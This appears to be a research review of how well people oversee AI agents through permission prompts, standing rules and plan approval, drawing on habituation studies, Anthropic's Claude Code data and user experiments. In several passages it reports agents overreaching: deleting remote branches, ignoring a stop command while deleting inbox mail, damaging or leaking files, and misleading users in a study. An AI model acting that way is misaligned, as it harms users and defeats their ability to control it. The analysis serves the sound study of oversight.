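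Böhme and Köpsell attribute blind acceptance to people having grown used to licence agreements, which they must accept before they can use a program. The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more often people accepted it blindly. The researchers separated considered from automatic answers by how long people took and whether they opened the online help. These signs are indirect, since a quick answer can come from someone who already knows what they want, but the experiment was very large and took place in real use.

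*The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them. This can happen even when people know the difference. Making warnings look different from notifications, or require a different response, reduced the effect.

Design can also encourage automatic approval. Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested cookie dialogs in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*. Participants who saw a default button agreed to more uses of their data than a control group. They were also less able to recall their choice correctly and regretted it more often.

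### What people do at browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked whether browser security warnings still work despite repetition, using Chrome and Firefox usage data on 25.4 million warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013. Malware warnings appear when a site may infect the computer, phishing warnings when it may be tricking people into giving up passwords, and certificate warnings when the browser can't verify that the site is what it claims to be.

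| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people heeded malware and phishing warnings much more often than certificate warnings. This was reasonable because malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while harmless but badly configured sites triggered many certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt say that it may be safe and rational to click through such false alarms, but that people may then learn to dismiss real warnings too.

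Warning design may explain only part of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The warnings did differ, and Firefox's certificate warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. But Chrome also blocked people completely from some important sites with certificate errors, whereas Firefox let them choose. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this difference in blocking could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

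Firefox also by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and continues past one, or 50 percent. In Chrome, they see ten and continue past nine, or 90 percent. Equally cautious people can therefore have very different approval rates, and the same would be true with two AI agents if only one let users set standing rules.

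Extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users continued more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84 percent of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people make one decision and then click as many times as the warning requires.

Chrome users also continued past the most common certificate error more often and faster than the others. They continued 82 percent of the time, typically in about 1.7 seconds, compared with 57 percent and about 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, the rarest of the three main errors. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but it also fits the other two explanations. The most common error appears on every visit to an affected site, so a returning user has seen it before and has some reason to think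 it harmless.

### Making people engage with the text

People can make extra clicks without looking at the text. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to direct people to the most important words in a dialog. Some only highlighted the words. Others kept the approve button inactive until an animation finished, or until the user swiped the mouse across the words or typed them out.

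The researchers hired people online to review games. They secretly ran one game's website, which displayed a dialog that looked as if it came from Windows. In the first experiment, the dialog offered to install software from either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, the game requested permission either to store a website cookie or to access all the files on the computer. Each of the 2,850 participants who reached a dialog saw only one version.

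| Dialog | Installed fake software | Installed real software | Allowed access to all files | Allowed a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Yellow highlight | 39% | 65% | 38% | 62% |
| Moving highlight, 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Moving highlight, then swipe | 32% | 67% | 30% | 49% |
| Type the key words | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

With the plain dialog, people accepted fake and legitimate software at nearly the same rate, and they approved a game's request for a cookie about as often as its request for every file. In the installation experiment, the devices roughly halved the number of people who accepted the fake software and prevented few legitimate installations. In the permission experiment, typing cut approvals of full file access to 7 percent, but it also cut approvals of a harmless cookie from 57 to 23 percent. Only about 30 to 40 people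 saw each combination of device and request. Only typing was reliably better than the plain dialog, and only when the researchers counted just the people who approved the request but couldn't identify the permission afterwards.

Refusals are hard to interpret because people can refuse a permission without understanding it. With the plain dialog, 17 of the 81 people whose game requested all their files refused but could not pick out the permission from a list afterwards. When the dialog required typing, 15 of 28 did the same. Many of those in the typing group probably gave up when they saw that they would have to type something, which made them safer but not better informed.

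Typing the publisher's name got some people to notice it, but they installed the fake software anyway. Of the 31 people who installed it despite having to type the name, 23 later identified the name correctly. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling and still installed the software often said that their antivirus program would protect them.

All of these people were seeing the devices for the first time. In a third experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes dismissing the same dialog as often as they could by clicking "Yes". After about half that time for most groups, a line that had been counting the dismissals changed to an instruction to click "No" and finish early. With the plain dialog, 14 percent obeyed the first time the instruction appeared, and 61 percent never did. The share who obeyed the first time was 15 percent with the yellow highlight, which had done well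 in the other experiments, 58 percent with swiping, and 73 percent with typing.

In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. When no design device drew attention to the changed text, the share of people who responded to it fell to about a third as repetitions increased. Some devices that delayed people also lost part of their effect, but swiping and typing, which forced people to interact with the changed text itself, did not.

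These devices slow people down on every harmless prompt. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, mostly because people had to learn what to do. With practice this fell below five seconds, but swiping still added three or four seconds each time. Over the thousand prompts in the earlier example, that comes to about an hour. Typing took longer, and people didn't get much faster with practice. The researchers expected typing to be "quite annoying" but thought it might suit decisions where a mistake would be particularly serious.

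Participants in the repetition experiments had little to lose by missing the message. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with 1,236 people and put money at stake in part of the study. There, participants earned a small bonus each time they clicked past a harmless dialog and lost everything they had earned if they clicked past an important one. Significantly fewer people ignored the important dialogs when money was at stake, and larger bonuses had a larger effect. A first loss also made people more careful, but only briefly.

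So attention responds to incentives, as we would expect if people neglect dialogs deliberately. But repetition still reduced attention when money was at stake, so deliberate neglect can't be the whole explanation. Busse and colleagues also note that answering dialogs was the participants' main task, whereas in ordinary life a dialog interrupts something else.

### A manifest shown once per task

An authority manifest that appears only once per task may still cause habituation in people who delegate often. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about twice as many manifests as the students in the field experiment saw permission lists, and the students' performance fell substantially within three weeks. Someone who delegates one task a week would have time to recover between manifests. But a manifest with a block of text above an Approve button looks much like a licence agreement,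 so habits from other screens may affect even the first one.

Reading is easier to justify for a manifest. If the translator spends 30 seconds on each, and one in 50 grants something she would refuse, she reads for 25 minutes to catch each one instead of nearly three hours. These numbers are invented, and the true rate for agents could be much lower. But a company can raise the rate by leaving out permissions the task doesn't need and by showing a manifest only when there is something to decide.

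The attention devices are harder to apply here. In the experiments, the researchers knew which words mattered and could make people swipe across them or type them. The translator's manifest has five lines, and making her type all of them before every task would be intolerable. The app could single out a permission the task doesn't need, such as "send messages for you", but it would be better not to request it at all. A forced pause makes more sense for a permission that the task might need and that only she can judge, such as permission to write to a client about a missing receipt.

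The translator would also need to know which permissions to refuse. The students in the field experiment had a list of four forbidden permissions, any one of which was reason enough to reject an app. She has no such list, and typing out a line would not tell her whether to allow it.

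## Do people check what agents ask to do while they work?

A coding agent can produce more permission prompts in one busy day than the students in the three-week app-store experiment saw in total. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it stops before running most commands so the user can approve or refuse them. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent.

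Many users no longer see permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either used that mode or turned off Claude's prompts for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed any command that ran a program in a language such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere just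 as a shell command can.

### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate of 97 percent is not enough to tell whether users review each command. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through without doing so, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests, and someone who never looked would approve 100 percent. Users who approve 97 percent could be careful people who refuse a few harmless requests to be safe, or careless people who occasionally refuse one by mistake.

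We need two figures to tell these users apart: the share of acceptable actions a person approves (the legitimate approval rate) and the share of actions violating their instructions that they approve (the unsafe approval rate). A careful reviewer has a high legitimate rate and a low unsafe rate, while someone who approves everything has a high rate for both. Anthropic's overall figure combines the two, and because most requests are harmless, we can infer almost nothing about the unsafe rate from it.

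The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also hard to interpret. As users add rules and switch to the bypass mode, the remaining prompts change, and so do the people who answer them. The model also improved over the same months, so it may have proposed fewer bad actions. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they don't accept everything it shows them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured the unsafe approval rate directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

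Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, and the rest approved it. With this many testers, chance could shift that percentage by about two points either way. Automated review, the alternative that Anthropic was testing, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The article gives no figure for how often testers refused ordinary prompts, which makes these numbers harder to interpret. If they refused about 3 percent, as Claude Code's users do, the 17 percent early in a session suggests at least some of them were reading the prompts. The 5 percent after 50 prompts would then be barely more than random refusals would produce.

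The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the research on habituation, but repetition may not explain all of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own code. In Busse and colleagues' experiments, people overlooked fewer important dialogs when their own money was at stake, so programmers might be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

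Some testers may have read the command without recognising the danger. The article doesn't list the commands or report whether testers could explain them afterwards, so its results don't distinguish testers who misunderstood the prompt from those who never looked at it.

Real overreach may be harder to spot than a planted command. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). Claude looked up the branches on a remote server and tried to delete a group of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A request for permission to delete branches looks like part of that task, whereas a planted command probably has little to do with what the tester was doing.

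Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment on August 7, 2026, in the article announcing automated review as the new default, a change it presented as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote the next day that he fully accepted that confirmation fatigue was real. He wanted more independent confirmation, but mainly of Anthropic's separate claim that automated review had stopped every attack in an outside evaluation. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human testers.

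Even so, only a very large bias would overturn the main finding. If programmers working on their own code refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59 percent of them. The exact refusal rate of 13.6 percent is much less certain, because it depends on commands that outsiders can't inspect.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions that ran under manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. We can't tell how many of these actions a person approved, because a broad standing rule may have let some run without a permission prompt.

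### What developers say about their own attention

Software practitioners say they are more attentive than Anthropic's testers turned out to be. Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time.

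These answers depend a good deal on the question. When the survey asked about attention to permissions in general, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention. People may also overestimate how careful they are, or be reluctant to admit that they click through prompts at work. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about agents.

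The interviews help explain why people stop reading. One practitioner said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. A third described generating code for a three-hour deadline without reading it, then testing it and shipping it when it worked.

Among practitioners, 76.6 percent said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain greater privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This would be a sensible way to ration attention, but people have to look at a prompt to know that it contains a deletion. If Anthropic's testers were using the same strategy, many of them must have either not looked at the prompt or not recognised what they saw.

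In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily. They asked the developers how often they approved each of seven types of action an agent might request without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21 percent, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet or connected services.

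Overall, 64 percent often approved at least one of the seven types without close review. One type was enough to be counted, so this doesn't mean that 64 percent ignore prompts in general. More worryingly, the developers who gave agents the most autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so approval may protect them least. They were no more likely than others to use other safeguards.

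Wu and colleagues also relied on people's own reports. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions they received, many because respondents had finished too quickly or failed attention checks. They had to do this to get usable data, but the remaining respondents may be more careful than the average developer.

### Commands without their effects

Sometimes closer reading would not have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of these, an agent had destroyed, damaged or leaked something. The rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

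User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for an informed decision. The prompts showed commands but not what the commands would do to the user's files. Some reports had both problems.

In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words. The user could also turn off future prompts for that editing command. Someone trying to approve a one-word change could therefore easily approve much larger changes in advance.

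Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. To know what they are approving, the user has to read that file and perhaps other files it uses. The phone prompts that Shen and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security, products often show file edits as a diff, a display that marks what the agent would add and remove. Most approval prompts in commercial products give less information, showing only a raw command on a single line. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. This may be because diffs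 encourage care or because careful people are more likely to use them.

The file-damage reports can't show how often this happens, because people post about an agent when something goes wrong, and no one counts the sessions in which an uninformative prompt did no harm. Zhong and colleagues used an AI agent to label the reports, though they checked its work by hand. Their examples are still good evidence that a company can't fix an uninformative prompt by making users look at it for longer.

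### Watching the agent and reviewing its work

Besides refusing prompts, users can supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. A February 2026 study by Anthropic, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in the same study, new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users gave it more freedom. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when necessary.

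That strategy works better when an agent has misunderstood the task, because it may work in the wrong direction for several minutes, giving the user time to notice. If the agent sends a message or deletes a file by mistake, the user may notice too late. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent named a misunderstanding or wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, but only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command.

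It is also unclear how closely people watch agents work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on mid-2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. They rarely monitored an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log. They gave agents small tasks and checked the results afterwards. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2 percent of survey respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during the work. Practices may have changed in the year between the interviews and the survey, as agents took on longer tasks. The difference may also come from the methods, since it is easier to tick a box about stopping an agent when necessary than to describe in an interview how often it happens.

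Reviewing the results works best when the user can see and reverse what the agent did, which is usually possible with code. But in 40 percent of the file-damage reports that gave the outcome, users could not undo the harm, for example because they lost files that had no backup. A leaked password also leaves no trace in the finished code, so a developer could not discover the leak by checking every line.

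People may also become less demanding when they review finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects during 2025. Reviewers could approve the code, request changes or just leave a comment. With the reviews ordered by the reviewers' experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth to 42.4 percent in the latest.

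Yu and colleagues found a smaller increase in the same paper when they divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, or 6.7 points. The increase is smaller partly because halves average out the extremes. The larger figure may also give more weight to the people who did the most reviews. Approval rates rose for 52 percent of reviewers and fell for 28 percent.

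Another explanation is that the agents earned reviewers' trust. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code if it gets better. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. They note that comments per review fell by 22 percent, which they consider more consistent with habituation than with trust alone, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

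Better code does not explain some of the other evidence as easily. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas improvements to the agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent handles well, though, and given it more of those. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The study therefore shows that people changed how they treated agents' work, but not whether the change was a mistake. It is also weaker evidence about runtime prompts than Anthropic's experiment, because it concerns finished code, which people review at their own pace.

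### When the agent itself is misleading

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether 303 people would notice an agent behaving oddly. Each person completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent that was misleading them. After each task, they reported whether they had noticed anything unusual. The researchers also compared three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside each of the agent's answers, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

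Among people who saw only the opening notice, 8.6 percent noticed something unusual or were unsure, and 2.7 percent could also describe correctly what was wrong. With the interrupting alert, the figures were 25 and 17.2 percent. The 8.6 percent figure appears in the paper's abstract and the 2.7 percent figure in its conclusion.

Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28 percent) noticed something. The smaller percentages may be shares of tasks, and the 28 percent may be the share of people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks, but the paper defines the smaller ones as shares of participants. The group sizes are also inconsistent, at about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, but even by the highest count, most participants did not notice anything wrong.

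The study suggests that people can't rely on their own suspicion as a backup, but it doesn't give an unsafe approval rate because participants were judging an agent's output, not answering permission prompts. Participants who missed the deception often trusted agents more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings had made them feel safer.

### Does expertise protect people?

Programmers can understand commands that most people can't, so we might expect them to catch more bad requests. The survey by Wu and colleagues and the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues allow some comparisons.

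| Study | Group with more relevant knowledge or care | What the study measured | That group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Careful reviewers of agents' code | Often approved some type of action without close review | 61% | 67% |
| Wu and colleagues | People aware of security or privacy problems with agents | Often approved some type of action without close review | 70% | 43% |
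| Li, Dai and colleagues | IT professionals, opening notice only | Noticed something unusual | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Li, Dai and colleagues | IT professionals, interrupting alert | Noticed something unusual | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The difference between careful code reviewers and other developers is small enough to be due to chance. People can evidently review an agent's code very carefully and still pay little attention to the actions it takes along the way. Permission prompts interrupt a programmer's job, whereas code review is an established part of it, with its own tools and customs.

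The result for people who knew about security problems is more surprising, because it remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier use therefore doesn't fully explain it. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. But the survey can't show that knowledge makes people careless. People who know about the risks may be quicker to notice that their reviews are superficial, or more willing to say so.

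Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that technical experts are often more susceptible to a misleading agent, because they focus on the quality of its work and assume it is honest. Their data support a weaker claim, that expertise gave no visible protection. Professionals and others differed by only a few points, and the paper doesn't report a statistical test for those differences, so expertise may not have done any harm. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI also did no better than those who didn't.

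Knowing about problems with AI systems may have helped a little. People who had heard of or experienced such problems, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something unusual 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for everyone else. Again, it is hard to know whether this made people more alert or whether alert people had already noticed more problems.

Experts do catch some bad requests at the prompt. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of Claude exceeding its instructions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The same article says that automated review is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Expertise can help when a person reads the prompt and it contains enough information to judge the request. But experts may still stop reading prompts after seeing dozens in a day, and they can't judge a script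 from a prompt that doesn't show its contents.

None of these studies compares programmers and other people on the same permission prompts, and most of the evidence concerns coding agents. The translator who wants her expenses sorted would understand little of a shell command. But if her agent showed her a message to a client and the client's address, she could spot a mistake in either more easily than any programmer could. She might do better than Anthropic's testers, at least for the first few messages. She has also already granted access that many professionals would refuse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9 percent of respondents said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information.

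## Do people decide better when asked before the agent starts?

If people answer runtime prompts badly because they get too many, one remedy is to ask them once, before the agent starts. The translator could then decide in advance whether her agent may write to clients, instead of answering dozens of prompts under a deadline.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that plans together with its user, argues that effort at the start saves effort later, because an early plan can show that the agent has misunderstood the task, and a user who has agreed to the plan can watch less closely afterwards. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends letting people review and edit plans before the agent acts, because the users it studied often felt stuck on a poor path after their first request. Some developers already give the agent instructions that limit it, or plan the task with it, before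 it starts work. These are two of the four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among the developers they interviewed.

Researchers have tested two ways of asking people before the agent starts, standing rules and plan approval. So far, neither has protected people as well as its supporters hoped.

### Four rules for a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most direct test of standing rules. It opens with the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Because instructions alone are not enough, Yan studied rules that software enforces, whatever the agent tries to do.

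In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day. The day involved 18 actions as the assistant sorted their email, got them to the airport and wrapped up their travel plans. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages. The screen didn't show which actions were overreach.

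Each participant used one of three permission systems. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and leaving ten for the 44 people in the group to decide. The other 35 people set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt. Yan had assigned every action to its category beforehand, so the classifier Yan built for real tools could not affect the results.

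| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Runtime prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (margin of error ±12 points) than those who approved each action, so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but this difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all its assigned actions in the other two groups, and its completion rate was also high with standing rules.

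The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40 percent. But people needed time to set them, and the total time saved, about 13 seconds, could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the rules to save more time in longer use, since people set them only once.

The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who decided on each one. The comparison with automated review therefore doesn't measure how much overreach a model would block on its own.

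### Where the 245 overreach decisions went

Thirty-five people with seven overreach actions each makes 245 decisions. Yan traced each of them from the standing rule to the outcome.

| Standing rule | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

People used most of their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. Of the 35 people, 16 chose "Ask me first" for all four categories. As a result, four-fifths of the overreach triggered runtime prompts, which the rules were supposed to make less important.

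The rule setters then approved 133 of the 199 actions that came back to them, or 67 percent. People who had no rules and saw every action approved 40 percent of the same seven actions, and those with automated review approved 46 percent. If the rule setters had approved 40 percent, they would have blocked about 61 percent of all overreach, roughly as much as the people without rules. So the rules themselves did little harm, and the gap between the groups comes from how people answered the prompts.

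Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who saw the prompts. Anyone who felt strongly about private messages could write a "Never" rule, which left the more relaxed people to answer prompts about those messages. But this can't explain why standing rules protected people less overall. Even with the automatic outcomes included, 60 percent of the overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40 percent under per-action approval.

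Consent fatigue is also a poor explanation, because the rule setters answered fewer prompts than the people who approved every action. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risks, so later prompts seemed routine. The study did not ask people why they approved, so this is only a guess.

The participants did not notice the difference. All three groups reported a high sense of control, and their ratings of control, effort and understanding did not differ reliably. A company that tested these designs by asking users whether they felt in control would have found nothing wrong with the standing rules.

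### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

Yan explains the many "Ask me first" rules by distinguishing a preference from a commitment. Someone who says she wants to be asked about spending has stated a preference about how to decide, but hasn't decided anything. "Never spend money" is a commitment because it settles cases she hasn't seen yet.

Firm rules can cause mistakes when the categories are broad. A "Never" rule for deletion would have stopped the assistant from permanently deleting an old work timesheet, but also from putting a promotional email in the trash, which was part of the task. The "Never" rules blocked 11 assigned actions. "Ask me first" avoids both allowing unwanted actions and blocking assigned ones for the moment, and it adds no work for the user until the prompts arrive.

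That explanation works less well for private information. Both actions in this category were overreach, so "Never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" and only ten chose "Never". Those 23 could not have known what would come up that day, and may have wanted to keep the option of saying yes.

People hesitated to set a rule even when they seemed to have made up their minds. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about eight invented examples, two for each category. In 22 cases, a rule setter gave the same answer to both examples in a category, either "Never" or "Do it automatically". The rule setter then set the matching rule in only half of these cases.

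An earlier "Never" did not predict a refusal very well either. In 56 cases, someone had said the assistant should never do something, set the category to "Ask me first" and then received a prompt for the matching overreach action. People approved 24 of the 56 requests.

Some of these people may have reconsidered, but the wording probably mattered too. One of the invented examples described an assistant looking through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The runtime prompt was only a request to read recent bank transactions, so people had to notice the overreach themselves. The translator would face the same difficulty if "Ask me first" showed her a well-written message to a client with no sign that it had nothing to do with her expenses.

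### Was it really overreach?

One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Nearly everyone who saw the request approved it, and a good human assistant might well have made the call without being asked. Yan counts the call as overreach because the task did not include it, but treats what the person wants as a separate standard. Most of these approvals were fine by that standard.

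| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
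| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The percentages are shares of the people who saw a prompt. The main result holds without the airport call. People asked to approve each action blocked about 68 percent of the remaining overreach, and rule setters blocked about 45 percent. Some participants may have wanted the travel insurance, so some approvals in the table may not be mistakes. But preferences are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because the rule setters would have had to want all seven actions more, from buying lounge passes to letting strangers learn that they were away.

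Another objection is that Yan did not assign everyone at random. Yan first assigned people randomly to the three groups, but the standing-rules group ended up small, so Yan later recruited more people for that group alone. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25 points, slightly larger than in the full sample. This is reassuring, although only 16 of the 94 had set rules.

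The three systems also differed in several ways. Rule setters had an extra step before they started, saw fewer prompts and watched some actions run automatically, so the experiment can't show that writing the rules itself made people approve more. Narrower rules might have done better, because a rule like "Never message anyone new" is easier to commit to than "Never send anything".

Finally, the simulated day took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk, which may have made people in every group approve requests more readily. The study is good evidence that asking people to set a few broad rules does not protect them by itself, but weaker evidence that such rules make matters worse. It needs to be repeated with real accounts over several weeks.

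### Plans that look right

Plan approval gives people something more concrete to judge than a category. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, it can replace step-by-step prompts with one decision, though some products require another approval later. The coding agent Devin, for example, submits its plan and later its finished code for approval.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on plans for everyday tasks. Its 248 participants used an assistant that handled six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment, a TV repair and a flight booking. For each task, the assistant produced a numbered plan and then carried it out. Three of the six plans were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans. Among both those who could and those who couldn't, about half could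 correct the assistant's actions as it worked. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

The 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted correct and flawed plans at the same rate, 87 percent of the time on average.

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. But their judgements were right only about half the time across the six tasks, the same as everyone else's. Editing slightly improved the flawed plan for the currency exchange, but it made all three correct plans worse on average. It also left people less confident in the plans and made the work more demanding.

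The researchers think people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The plans were neatly structured and mentioned most of what the task required. One participant found planning difficult and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

The experiment may overstate how gullible participants were. The currency plan was flawed because it put two transactions in one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. The tutorial explained this rule, but a person reading the plan would still have seen both transactions listed. The credit card plan also counted as flawed, but it led to the right result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not unreasonable. Participants also earned only five pence for each good plan, which gave them little reason to study the details.

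The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations older than the models in today's agents. Newer models make fewer planning mistakes, so someone who trusts every plan will be right more often. But this doesn't mean people have become better at spotting the remaining bad plans, which may now be even more convincing.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), which used a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o, also found that people struggled with flawed plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and people's feedback was generally less accurate on these than on the two without errors.

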